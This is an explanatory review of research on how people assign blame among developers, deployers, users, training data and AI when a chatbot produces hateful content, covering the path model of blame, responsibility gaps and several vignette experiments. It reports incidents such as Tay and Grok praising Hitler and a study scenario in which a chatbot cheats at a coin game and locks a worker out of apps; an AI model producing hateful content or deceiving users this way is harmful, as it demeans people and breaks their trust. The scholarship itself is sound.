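# Who people blame when a chatbot produces hateful content, and who could have prevented it

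## The parties behind a chatbot's words and what it means to blame them

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous collection of text to predict which words come next and writes replies by repeating such predictions. Some replies are hateful content, meaning text that attacks or demeans people for a group trait such as race, religion or disability. Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and xAI's Grok in 2025, for example, both posted praise of Hitler. Whom people blame for such incidents is a separate question from who could have prevented them. Psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have all studied these questions, but mostly for other harms, such as car crashes or bad advice.

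### Who contributes to a hateful reply

Imagine an online shop with a customer-service chatbot. A customer writes that a parcel will arrive too late for a religious holiday and asks for a refund. The chatbot answers that people of that religion always want something for nothing.

People who had never heard of the shop first wrote that prejudice down, and other people selected their text as part of the training data, the text from which the language model learned. The developer is the organisation that trained the language model, first on this large text collection and then through post-training, which teaches a language model how to answer and what to refuse. The deployer, here the shop, put the chatbot in front of customers and gave it a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user writes. The owner has final authority over the chatbot and profits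 from it. The user wrote the message that drew the reply, innocently in this case, though other users coax chatbots into hateful content on purpose. The language model computed the reply, and a hosting platform, such as a social network, may carry it to a wider audience.

Other lists divide the parties differently. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, adds "integrators", who build search tools, prompts and interfaces around someone else's language model, and "overseers", who check the result. *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems* (Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parties that Twitter users held responsible for various failures into ten groups, including the government, the news media and the training data.

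One firm often fills several of these roles. In 2025 xAI trained Grok, ran it, and owned X, the social network on which it posted. But Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the division of fault between two such companies as mainly a matter for their contract. The contract may settle who pays, but an outsider wouldn't know from it which company could have stopped the reply.

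### Blame, cause, control and liability

Calling the shop "responsible" for the insult could mean at least four things. Blame is the moral judgement that a party is at fault. Causal responsibility is the judgement that a party helped cause the outcome, whether or not it was at fault. Control is a party's power to make the harmful output more or less likely. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair the harm.

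Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use a broad test for causes. A party counts as a cause if its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The customer passes this test because there would have been no reply without the message. Porter and colleagues argue that causing a harm is normally required for blame or liability but is never enough, and they warn that people who forget this tend to focus on whoever was closest to the event.

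The four can easily apply to different parties. Suppose the developer changed the language model overnight without telling the shop, and the insult appeared the next morning. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that developers do make such changes after release. The customer is a cause and deserves no blame. The developer had most of the control. The shop had little control over the change, but if the law gives the customer a claim at all, it may well be against the shop. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) mentions a case in which a company was liable for its chatbot's words because it had presented the chatbot on its web page as an assistant for users. Whether the shop also deserves blame depends on further facts, such as whether it ever tested the chatbot.

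### The path model of blame

Which further facts matter to people is a question for psychology. The best-known answer for present purposes is the path model of blame, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, present as an ordered series of judgements:

1. The observer notices an event that breaks a norm.
2. The observer asks whether an agent (a person or a group) caused it. If none did, the observer may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame.
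3. If an agent did cause it, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally.
4. If so, the agent's reasons decide the matter. Good reasons bring blame close to zero and bad ones bring it to its maximum.
5. If not, the observer asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event, and then whether the agent had the capacity to do so, which includes being able to foresee it. Blame follows only if both answers are yes.

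Judging an act wrong is only the first step in blaming someone for it, so an observer can find the chatbot's sentence vile and still blame no one.

Malle's laboratory tested the order of the steps by telling participants about a bad event and letting them ask whatever they liked. People asked first about causes, then about intention, and, if the act was intentional, about reasons. When the event was unintentional, they asked many questions about prevention, but also asked about background details and other people's involvement. In a second test, the researchers offered participants different kinds of information to accept or refuse. The same order appeared even when participants had only two seconds to choose.

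Not everyone accepts the path model. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, argue that people often start by suspecting that someone is to blame and then revise the evidence to fit. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, holds that blame shapes judgements of cause as well as following from them. If Alicke and colleagues are right, someone who already dislikes an AI company will judge that it could easily have foreseen its chatbot's outburst. Malle and colleagues point out, however, that people who blame in public must give grounds, and the model's steps are the grounds that others accept and can check. The model can therefore serve as a checklist for whether blame is deserved, even if people don't follow its steps when they form their judgements.

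The answers below apply the checklist to the shop's chatbot. They are rough judgements about a made-up case, and some are open to dispute.

| Party | Cause of the reply? | Intention? | Obligation to prevent it? | Capacity to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the training data | Faintly: each wrote a tiny part of the text | Perhaps to insult, but not through a chatbot | Not to write hate; nothing specific to chatbots | Almost none once the text was public |
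| Selectors of the training data | Yes | Rarely | Yes, as part of the job | Partial: nobody can read it all |
| Developer | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Large, though not complete |
| Deployer | Yes | Rarely, unless it asked for offensive humour | Yes, towards its customers | Partial: it can test, instruct or withdraw the chatbot |
| Owner | Yes, through decisions on staff, money and release | Rarely | Yes | Large, through orders to others |
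| User | Yes | No here; yes for a user who coaxes | Not to seek hateful content | None here; a user who coaxes can simply stop |
| Hosting platform | Of its spread more than of its wording | Rarely | Depends on law and its own rules | Mostly after the event |
| Language model | Yes | Not on the usual view | None in law | No capacity of the kind that blame requires |

Most of the companies' answers fall on the unintentional path, where blame depends on whether they had the obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm. A user who coaxes a chatbot into producing hateful content is on the intentional path, where reasons matter. A safety researcher who provokes a slur to report it has a justification that a troll lacks. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) likewise argues that users are responsible for framing a task deceptively, but that this does not reduce anyone else's responsibility.

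Unlike the other parties, the language model may not be eligible for blame. Malle and colleagues hold that an agent is eligible only if it can understand and remember norms and intentionally adjust its behaviour to them. Porter and colleagues report that most philosophers deny AI systems this status. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) repeats the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's comparison of a computer to the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but has no intentions.

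Ordinary people are less strict about what can be blamed. How much they blame a machine depends partly on mind perception, the degree to which they think it can plan and decide (agency) and feel (experience). In *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, Maninger and Shank (2022) write that most people see machines as having something between a mind and no mind. They found that people blamed machines less than humans for comparable violations, but still blamed them somewhat. An example from Malle and colleagues suggests that people may also blame whoever is responsible for the machine. When a dog bites a child in the park, people quickly look for its owner. Whether people treat a chatbot more like the dog or more like a rude employee should then affect how much they blame the company.

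### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Many entries in the table are "partial", which reflects a familiar difficulty that Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is responsible for the result. According to Cooper and colleagues, machine learning makes this problem worse. A bias can enter with the choice of training data and grow when engineers later pick the "best" of several trained versions, and many firms build on language models that other firms trained, so the list of contributors has no obvious end. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that because no single party controls a specific chatbot output, each can point to the complexity of the system to reduce its own share of responsibility. *Large Language Models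 as Search Engines* notes that language model providers also use their terms of service to place responsibility for outputs on users.

Thompson doesn't think that when many people contribute to a harm, they are all excused. The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because, if it excused one person, it would excuse each of the others. Ignorance is a weak excuse too. To be responsible for a mistake, an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were probable. Thompson concedes that a large harm can exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults, and therefore wants organisations to name overseers in advance, with a duty to find and repair dangerous structures. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through the stages of development as a solvable technical problem.

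The philosopher Andreas Matthias makes a more radical argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He reasons that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual how it will behave, so control passes from the maker to the operator. If the machine departs from the manual, the maker is responsible for the defect. Matthias argues that responsibility can't be assigned this way when a machine keeps learning while in use. He imagines a self-adjusting elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour before an important meeting. The operator didn't choose this, and the maker can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control to be justly blamed. He thinks society must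 either accept the gap or give up such machines, and he considers giving them up unrealistic. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to today's AI agents, whose behaviour depends on a system prompt from one party, a user's prompt from another, and whatever the agents encounter while they work.

The argument only partly fits chatbots. The elevator keeps learning while in use, but most chatbots run on a language model that stays fixed between updates, so the developer can put thousands of trial questions to the same model that customers will use. Part of the argument still applies, because language models are neural networks, and nobody can work out everything a neural network will do by inspecting it. People have to infer its behavior from tests, and a low failure rate doesn't show which customer will be insulted. The developer can foresee that the chatbot will produce some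 insult, but not which one.

That is enough to support the most common reply to Matthias, that makers who release an unpredictable system are answerable for releasing it. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling such elevators if it failed to advertise their dangers properly, but he sets the matter aside as a different point. For chatbots it seems to be the main point, because after Tay no developer could call hateful output a surprise. In the path model's terms, the reply moves attention from the chatbot's unintended sentence to the company's intentional release. Observers can then ask for the company's reasons for going ahead, as well as what it had tested and what it knew.

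In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener finds many responsible people where Matthias finds none. In his view, anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. His model is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The parents may demand an account from the driver, and he may not dismiss the death as nothing to do with him. But answering means explaining, acknowledging and sometimes apologising, and a driver who took due care can still reject blame. Kiener therefore closes the responsibility gap for answering but leaves it partly open for blame. A developer that tested its chatbot thoroughly would owe the insulted customer an explanation but might deserve little blame. That defence would not be available to a developer that skipped the tests.

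### Two ways to measure blame

Researchers use one of two methods to measure how people spread blame among these parties, and the same opinion can look quite different under each. In a forced-share measure, respondents divide 100% of the responsibility among the listed parties. With separate ratings, they rate each party's fault on its own scale, so they can blame all of them heavily.

Suppose a user provokes a chatbot into a hateful reply, and two invented respondents rate how much they blame each party. Ana is furious with nearly everyone. Ben agrees with her about who is worse than whom, but blames each party half as much. Assume that both divide the blame in strict proportion to their ratings, which real people may not do.

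| | Developer | Deployer | User | AI | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, separate ratings (0 to 100) | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | not listed |
| Ben, separate ratings (0 to 100) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | not listed |
| Ana or Ben, forced shares | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | not listed |
| Ana, forced shares, longer list | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

Forced shares hide the difference between Ana and Ben. They also depend on which parties or things are on the list. In the last row, the researcher has added the training data, which Ana would rate 50, and the developer's share drops from 40% to 32% even though Ana blames the developer just as much as before. This matters for claims about scapegoating, in which blame shifts from one party to another, usually from a company to its AI. Under forced shares, any blame given to the AI reduces someone else's share, so arithmetic alone can look like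 scapegoating. Only separate ratings can show that people actually blame the company less.

Answers can also depend on whether a question asks about "responsibility" or "blame". Malle and colleagues leave the word "responsibility" out of their theory because people use it to mean cause, duty, intention or blame. They cite studies in which differences in intention or justification changed ratings of responsibility less than ratings of blame. A respondent who calls the AI 30% responsible may mean only that it produced the words.

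Courts still need to divide blame into shares, because American juries often have to assign each party a percentage of the fault to help set the damages. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had mock jurors first mark each party as having some fault or none, and then divide 100% among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They then removed the AI, because the law does not recognise it as a person that can bear fault, and asked again. The other three shares together had to rise by exactly the AI's former share, so such an experiment can show which of them people blame more once the AI is gone.

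## Experiments that ask people to divide blame between the AI and its makers

In a vignette experiment, people judge a short written scenario with one detail varied at random. A few of these experiments use scenarios based on real incidents in which an AI system discriminated against or demeaned people. Their results seem to conflict at first. In one, the incident made only the AI look worse. In another, people assigned the AI less than a tenth of the responsibility and its makers most of the rest.

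### What a violation changes

In *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, Shank and DeSanti (2018) used seven events that the news media had presented as moral violations by AI. In one, the AI judge of a beauty contest picked mostly light-skinned winners. They varied whether the violation happened at all and whether the text explained the AI's algorithm. They asked about the AI, the organisation behind it, the programmer and the users.

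Microsoft's Twitter bot Tay very probably featured in one of the seven events. Shank, who worked on this experiment, later wrote a paper with Maninger that lists "Twitterbots using racist slurs" as an example of AI misconduct. It cites the experiment for that example, next to an article about Tay by Neff and Nagy. But the experiment's main results pool all seven events, so they don't show how people judged a hateful bot in particular.

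Participants were more likely to report a moral violation if the event contained one, and also if they had read about the algorithm. Noticing a broken norm is the first step of the path model, but only 43.5% of participants were sure of a violation when the event contained one. A violation is less obvious in a list of contest winners than in a tweet praising Hitler, so the figure for hateful content alone might well be higher.

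People judged the AI to have acted more wrongly when the event included a violation than when it didn't, but they did not judge the organisation, the programmer or the users more harshly. This makes sense if people judge humans by their choices, because the organisation had built and released the same AI in both versions and only the AI's behaviour differed. Participants could have taken the violation as a sign that the organisation hadn't tested its AI properly, but on average they either didn't draw that conclusion or didn't hold it against the organisation.

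Participants thought the AI had moderate awareness and intention. Reading an explanation of the algorithm didn't weaken this impression and, if anything, led people to see slightly more of a mind in the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI also judged its conduct to be more intentional and more wrong.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with a total of 1,153 participants, found that unfairness and harm led people to blame an AI's designers and users more, but had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI. In one comparison, when an AI system gave a discriminatory explanation for what it had done, participants blamed its developers and users more but did not blame the system more.

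The contrast may come from what the researchers varied. Shank and DeSanti compared a violation with no violation. The comparison just described varied the AI's stated reason, and a discriminatory reason looks like something that people built in or failed to remove. Some participants in *Blaming Humans and Machines* made this point when explaining why they didn't blame the AI, saying that humans program it and use it. How much participants blamed the machine depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine was appropriate at all. If people judge chatbots the same way, a company would get more blame when a leaked system prompt explains a hateful reply than for the reply alone.

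### Who gets the largest share

In the first of three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) asked 180 people online to split 100% of the responsibility for AI misconduct among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Each person judged three of five scenarios based on real incidents. In these, an AI showed violent videos to children, labelled photos of African Americans as gorillas, displayed discriminatory attitudes towards people with disabilities, put high-status staff first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines, or kept important news from the public.

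On average, participants assigned 40.5% of the blame to the programmer, 34.8% to the company, 16.9% to the government and 7.8% to the AI. The AI's share had a standard deviation of 10.2 percentage points, larger than its mean. Since a share can't be negative, most participants probably gave the AI very little blame while a minority gave it much more.

Of the five scenarios, the one about disability sounds most like hateful content, but Joo prints only the gorilla scenario in full and doesn't specify in the article whether the AI that discriminated against disabled people was a chatbot. The photo-labelling AI demeaned people for their race, but it did so by labelling pictures, not in conversation.

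Joo's result and Shank and DeSanti's can both be true of the same people, because Shank and DeSanti measured a change and Joo measured a level. Suppose people rate the wrongness of a company's conduct at 50 out of 100 whether or not anything goes wrong, because they object to the way it releases software. They rate the AI at 0 when all goes well and at 10 after a violation. Only the AI's rating has risen, which is Shank and DeSanti's result. But if people divide responsibility in proportion to their ratings after the violation, they will give the company five times as much as the AI, and Joo's participants gave it about four and a half times as much. Shank and DeSanti's result could therefore be used to support a headline that people "blame the AI", and Joo's a headline that they "blame the makers".

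Joo collected all the data in January and February 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, so few participants could have had a long conversation with a fluent chatbot. They saw little mind in the AIs they read about, rating the AI's agency at 2.5 and its experience, or capacity to feel, at 1.6 on scales from 1 to 7.

People who saw more of a mind in the AI also gave it more responsibility. Each additional point of perceived mind went with 3.8 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company, while the programmer's and the government's shares did not change significantly. Joo writes that people who credited the AI with more experience gave the company more responsibility, but the correlation in the same article is negative (r = −0.23). The coefficient Joo reports for the company is probably a copying error, since it is identical to the one for the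 AI and the negative correlation fits the rest of the analysis.

### Does a human-like AI shield the company?

The first study could not show that perceiving a mind in an AI causes people to shift blame, because blaming the AI may instead cause them to perceive a mind in it. Joo therefore varied how human the AI sounded in the other two studies.

The second study had 163 participants, who read about the vaccine queue, the withheld news or both. In the human-like version, the AI had a name, an age and hobbies. The vaccine AI, for example, was described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking, coffee and *Star Wars*. In the plain version, the AI was described only as a program. Participants then rated how far each party was "at fault" on separate scales from 1 to 7.

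In the third study, 101 participants again divided 100% of the blame, this time with more detail about the humans. In the scenario, a company, Videy, planned and paid for a video AI, and a programmer, Hana, developed it. An AI management team made the final decisions with the algorithm about which videos were safe for children. A mother then found her three-year-old repeatedly watching a cartoon in which an escalator trapped a woman and left her bleeding. The human-like version described the AI as Tony, a fun-loving guitar player who had situational awareness and could make intentional decisions.

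The arrows in the table run from the plain version to the human-like one.

| Party | Study 1: share of responsibility | Study 2: fault, from 1 to 7 | Study 3: share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.8% | 2.4 → 3.0 | 5.8% → 10.2% |
| Programmer | 40.5% | 5.8 → 6.1 | 22.5% → 25.4% |
| Company | 34.8% | 5.6 → 6.0 | 29.5% → 23.2% |
| Government | 16.9% | 5.0 → 5.2 | 11.2% → 11.1% |
| AI management team | not listed | not listed | 31.0% → 30.1% |

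In both experiments, people blamed the AI more when it sounded human, but still far less than they blamed the company. The AI's name may have inflated the effect in Study 2, because Joo called the vaccine AI "Tay" only in the human-like version. Anyone who remembered Microsoft's bot had a reason to think badly of that name.

The evidence that the company benefits is much weaker. In Study 2, participants rated every human party as slightly more at fault when the AI sounded human, although the differences could be due to chance. For the company, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, so if the AI's sounding human shifted any blame away from the company, the shift was probably very small.

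In Study 3 the company's share of the blame fell by 6.3 percentage points, which Joo interprets as partial support for scapegoating. The result depends on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-tailed test would double the p-value from 0.045 to about 0.09, above the conventional limit of 0.05. A one-tailed test is easier to defend when researchers have said in advance what they expect. Joo had predicted that somebody's blame would fall but not whose, and tested all four human parties. A single borderline result among four tests is weak evidence, although the company was the natural candidate after Study 1.

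The description of Tony is also a problem because it combines hobbies with a claim that the AI can make intentional decisions. If that claim is true, people who blame the AI more are following the path model rather than being misled by its name and hobbies.

The company's blame fell only when people had to divide 100% of the blame among the parties. Joo suggests that participants found it harder to tell the parties' roles apart when they rated each one separately. But in Study 2 they rated the AI at 2.4 and the programmer at 5.8, so they had no trouble telling those two apart. A simpler explanation is that when the shares must add up to 100%, giving more blame to the AI means giving less to someone else.

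Study 2 shows how a party's share of the blame can fall even when people blame it more. A rating of 1 meant no fault at all, so each party's share can be calculated by subtracting 1 from every average and dividing each result by the total. When the AI is more human-like, the company's rating rises from 5.63 to 6.04, but its share falls from 31.3% to 30.7%. The programmer's and the government's shares also fall, while the AI's rises from 9.2% to 12.4%. A researcher who saw only the shares would report that a human-like AI had reduced the blame on all three, although participants had blamed each of them a little more.

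In Study 3, however, the AI's gain doesn't fully explain the company's loss. The AI gained 4.4 percentage points. If the other parties had lost these points in proportion to their shares, the company would have lost about 1.4 points, but it lost 6.3, while the programmer gained 2.8. Participants may have moved some responsibility from the company to the programmer, whom the scenario introduced by name as Hana, or the pattern may be noise in a small sample.

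Studies 2 and 3 also used different scenarios and lists of parties, and Study 2 asked about fault while Study 3 asked about responsibility. A cleaner test would show everyone the same scenario and randomly assign the type of question. Joo notes that Dong and Bocian (2024) found a similar mismatch between shares and ratings in earlier work on AI, and advises caution in interpreting the results.

An experiment with a chatbot, in which people rated each party's blame separately, points away from scapegoating. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025), 298 people learned about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after seeking help from a service that a clinician had recommended. The patient had either talked to a company's virtual mental health assistant or phoned a human helpline worker, and the helper was caring, followed a script or was uncaring.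 Participants rated the blame of the helper, the founder of the company or helpline, and the clinician, each from 0 to 100.

When Ben, a human employee, was uncaring, participants blamed him much more than his boss or the clinician. When the chatbot BeBetter was uncaring, the blame they assigned to it, its founder and the clinician did not differ significantly. They blamed BeBetter about as much as Ben, but their average blame across the three parties was higher in the AI version, so the extra blame presumably fell on the founder and the clinician. An uncaring chatbot seems to draw less blame away from the people above it than an uncaring employee does, and may draw none away.

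The harm in this scenario is self-harm, and hateful content might produce different results. Qiao and colleagues also applied a strict correction for their many comparisons, so they could have missed a moderate difference between the chatbot and its founder. Even so, the result seems inconsistent with Joo's 7.8%. The type of question or the three years between the two experiments could explain the gap. It may also matter that BeBetter talked to the victim. Participants often justified their ratings by how directly a party had been involved, and a chatbot, unlike a vaccine-ranking program, is in direct contact with the person it harms.

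### The same wrong by a human and by an AI

Other experiments keep the act the same and vary who commits it. They show how much blame people withhold from the AI itself. Some of that blame might go to its makers, but these experiments can't show how people divide blame among the parties behind a chatbot.

The second study by Maninger and Shank gives the clearest numbers. It had 281 participants and used matched scenarios covering several kinds of moral violation. People thought the acts were almost equally wrong whoever committed them, at 3.41 out of 5 for artificial agents and 3.56 for humans, but they blamed the artificial agents much less, at 2.34 compared with 3.88. They considered the act intentional in 82% of ratings of humans and 44% of ratings of artificial agents, and thought the artificial agents had much less ability to change the outcome.

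When the researchers controlled for what participants thought about intention, reasons, ability and the other steps of the path model, most of the difference in blame disappeared. People apparently apply the same rules to both but believe that the machine had less intent and less ability.

Two of the scenarios resemble abuse by a chatbot, although they concern a woman's weight and not race, religion or disability. A weight-loss kiosk tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans, and an image-labelling website identifies a woman's selfie as an overweight bulldog. The researchers class both as harm, and conclude that people blame machines for harm much as they blame humans. That conclusion holds only after the statistical adjustment, so it means that people would blame the kiosk like a human if they thought it as capable and deliberate as a human, which they generally don't.

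In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) took wrongs by AI that people had reported encountering in their own lives and wrote nearly identical scenarios with human wrongdoers. Participants judged the humans' actions to be more wrong and more intentional, and the humans to be more blameworthy. In a second study, some participants saw both versions, but this made no significant difference, so seeing only one case does not explain the gap. Participants often explained that the AI was programmed and so could not have intended the result. They disagreed about the humans, with some holding the person fully responsible and others seeing an honest mistake.

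Discrimination follows the same pattern. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment by Bigman and colleagues (2022) in which discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a human. Maninger and Shank, citing earlier work by the same group, attribute this to people's reluctance to ascribe a prejudiced motive to something with only a partial mind. A slur is offensive largely because of the contempt it expresses, so a reader who believes that a chatbot can't feel contempt may be less outraged by its slurs than by the same words from a person.

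In the first study of *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people judged a misbehaving chatbot more harshly than a human assistant, but in the second they judged an AI less harshly than a human. The second study also found that an AI's behaviour affected how people judged all AIs, but found no such effect for humans. One company's hateful chatbot could therefore damage the standing of every other company's chatbot, a harm that a list of the parties to a single incident leaves out. Banks (2025) claims in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* that people generally blame AI more than humans for similar behaviour, but cites Wilson and colleagues, whose results point the other way.

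A human who works with an AI may also receive less blame. Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019), in *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, rewrote accounts of four real violations by AI so that an AI decided alone, a human decided alone, a human monitored an AI, or an AI made a recommendation to a human. People faulted a human who monitored an AI less than one who decided alone or acted on an AI's recommendation.

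Shank and colleagues warn that this creates an opportunity to use AI as a scapegoat. But people faulted the AI about equally in all the arrangements, so the blame the monitor escaped did not shift to the AI. The human's smaller role could by itself explain the lower blame. Such leniency toward an employee who monitors a chatbot may be fair if the chatbot posts faster than anyone can read, but less so if the employee had time to stop a hateful post and let it through.

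### The missing answer

Experiments on blame almost never let people say that a chatbot learned a slur from its training data, though that is an obvious suspicion. *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for example, examines how people assign responsibility among companies, developers and the AI system. The closest to an exception is Cui's undated project summary, *Blame the Bot?*, which included an "AI trainer" among the possible targets of blame.

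| Experiment | What went wrong | Whom participants could blame |
|---|---|---|
| Shank and DeSanti | Seven real events, very probably including Tay | AI, organisation, programmer, users |
| Joo | Five real incidents, including racist photo labels | AI, programmer, company, government; in Study 3 also the AI management team |
| *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | Moral violations involving AI | AI, developers, companies |
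| *Blaming Humans and Machines* | Harm by AI systems, including discrimination | AI, designers or developers, users |
| Qiao and colleagues | Self-harm after talking to a chatbot | AI, founder, clinician |
| Cui | Biased hiring decisions, some with racial slurs | AI or human wrongdoer, AI trainer, society |

In Joo's gorilla scenario, participants read that the AI "learns what to identify through a set of examples", but they had no way to record a judgement about the examples. Someone who thought the examples included too few Black faces had to blame the programmer, the company or the AI. Some of the 40.5% assigned to the programmer may therefore be blame for the choice of training data, but nobody can tell how much.

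Few people might use the option. When Franklin and colleagues classified 563 tweets that assigned responsibility, mostly for failures of AI, only six blamed the training data. The incidents involved things like exam grades, car crashes and hiring, though, and none involved a hateful chatbot. Users of role-playing chatbots don't seem to think of data first either. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), they blamed the platform, the character's creator or themselves for unpleasant conversations.

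Companies have a reason to mention data, and people's reactions to that excuse are worth testing. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, came close to testing this. In its scenario about bias, the chatbot's apology blamed biased training data. Many participants drew their own distinctions between the code, the programmer and the company. The researchers ask how people would have reacted if the apology had blamed one of those instead, which they did not test.

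Hateful chatbot text is just as rare in this research. Banks interviewed 28 people about seven invented ChatGPT conversations, each written to violate a different moral norm. In the harshest, the chatbot tells a user who has had a bad day that other people may find them exhausting. In others, it cheats at a coin game, locks a worker out of leisure apps, and invents a Hawaiian hotel inside a volcano. Across all seven, it never attacks anyone for belonging to a particular group.

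In Cui's experiment, 224 participants, half of them White, read about a biased hiring decision by either a human, "Tod Smith", or an AI, "TodSMith". The blatant version contained explicit racial slurs, and the subtle version contained an unfair but neutral-sounding justification. Participants blamed the human more than the AI, especially when the bias was blatant. They blamed the AI trainer more when the wrongdoer was an AI.

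The human result fits the other comparisons and suggests that slurs widen the gap in blame between human and machine. The trainer result is less informative, since a human wrongdoer has no AI trainer and people would be unlikely to blame one. Cui's summary gives no average ratings, so it doesn't show whether participants blamed the trainer more than the AI, or whether slurs affected that difference. A hiring decision also differs from a chat because the victim loses out on a job as well as being insulted.

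No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown people a hateful chatbot reply and let them blame the training data for it. Anyone who runs one will have to decide what to call that option, because a participant who chooses "the data" may mean only that it was a cause, or may mean to blame the people behind it. Blaming the people who wrote the text shifts blame away from the developer, but the people who selected it often work for the developer, so blaming them implicates it.

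## Experiments on what moves blame from one party to another

After a hateful reply, a company might describe its chatbot as a mere tool, explain how the reply came about, or point out that a user provoked it. Researchers have varied such details in experiments and measured how each party's blame changed. Usually one party's blame rose or fell while the others' hardly changed. The clearest case of one party's blame rising as the other's fell was when a human and a machine had each acted independently.

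### Describing AI in human terms

Critics object to phrases such as "the model thinks" because they may lead people to treat software as a responsible being. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes opinions. They recruited people in the United States with no computer science background between January and May 2026, and 815 of them passed a reading test.

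Participants judged six short cases in which AI contributed to a harm, read seven or eight pages adapted from published articles, and then judged six new cases. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people online. Each text came in a human-like version and a plain version with the same content. For example, where the human-like version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the plain version states that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". For each case, participants ranked three parties from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3), without ties. The table gives the average ranks before and after reading for those who read about language models.

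| Party | Human-like version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| User | 1.77 → 1.72 | 1.85 → 1.75 |
| Developer or deployer | 2.06 → 2.09 | 1.97 → 2.01 |
| AI | 2.17 → 2.19 | 2.18 → 2.25 |

The second set of cases differed from the first, so a change in rank means little by itself. The researchers therefore compared the change between the two versions and found little difference. They expressed the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the same data. With both topics combined, the data were 6.4 to 7.3 times more likely if wording had no effect than if it typically moved a party by about a quarter of a rank. For language models alone, the result for the developer or deployer also favoured no effect, but the results for the user and the AI were inconclusive.

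Of the 815 participants, 97 instead read alarming articles about AI, including an account of how Tay began posting offensive tweets within a day of its release. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session can change opinions. But the evidence favoured no change in how they ranked users and developers, and was inconclusive on how they ranked the AI.

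Joo, by contrast, found that people blamed an AI somewhat more when it had a name and hobbies. Joo gave these human traits to the AI that had done the harm, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only what people had read about AI in general. A company that gives its chatbot a human persona may therefore affect blame more than a newspaper that writes "the model thinks". A change in blame may also not show up in rankings, because a person can blame the AI twice as much as before and still rank it last.

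The cases included wrong homework answers, false allergy information and a deliberate misinformation campaign, but none involved hateful content. In many of them, a person passed on the AI's mistakes without checking, which may be why users were judged the most responsible. The categories were sometimes ambiguous. For example, a restaurant whose chatbot misinforms a customer about allergens can be seen as both a user of the AI and its deployer.

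### What the AI knew

In the path model, an agent that knew of a risk and went ahead deserves more blame than one that could not have known. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, tested whether people apply this to machines. Their 347 participants read about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser despite a 20% risk that it will pollute the groundwater. Half the participants read that many local people then fell seriously ill, and the other half read that nobody did.

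The robot came in three versions. The simplest had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but no concept of pollution or human health. The second also had those two concepts, could hold a conversation, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The third added something like emotions. People blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and adding emotions made no significant difference. The effect was fairly large, with a partial eta squared of 0.131, where 0.06 is conventionally medium and 0.14 large. This statistic is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for, leaving aside variation explained by the other factors in the experiment.

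Kneer and Stuart's data only weakly support their conclusion that people shift blame from the company to the robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated. The effect on the company's blame just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), and its size, 0.017, was about an eighth of the effect on the robot's blame. The clearer finding was that participants thought it more wrong of Shill & Co. to put the simplest robot in charge of the fields.

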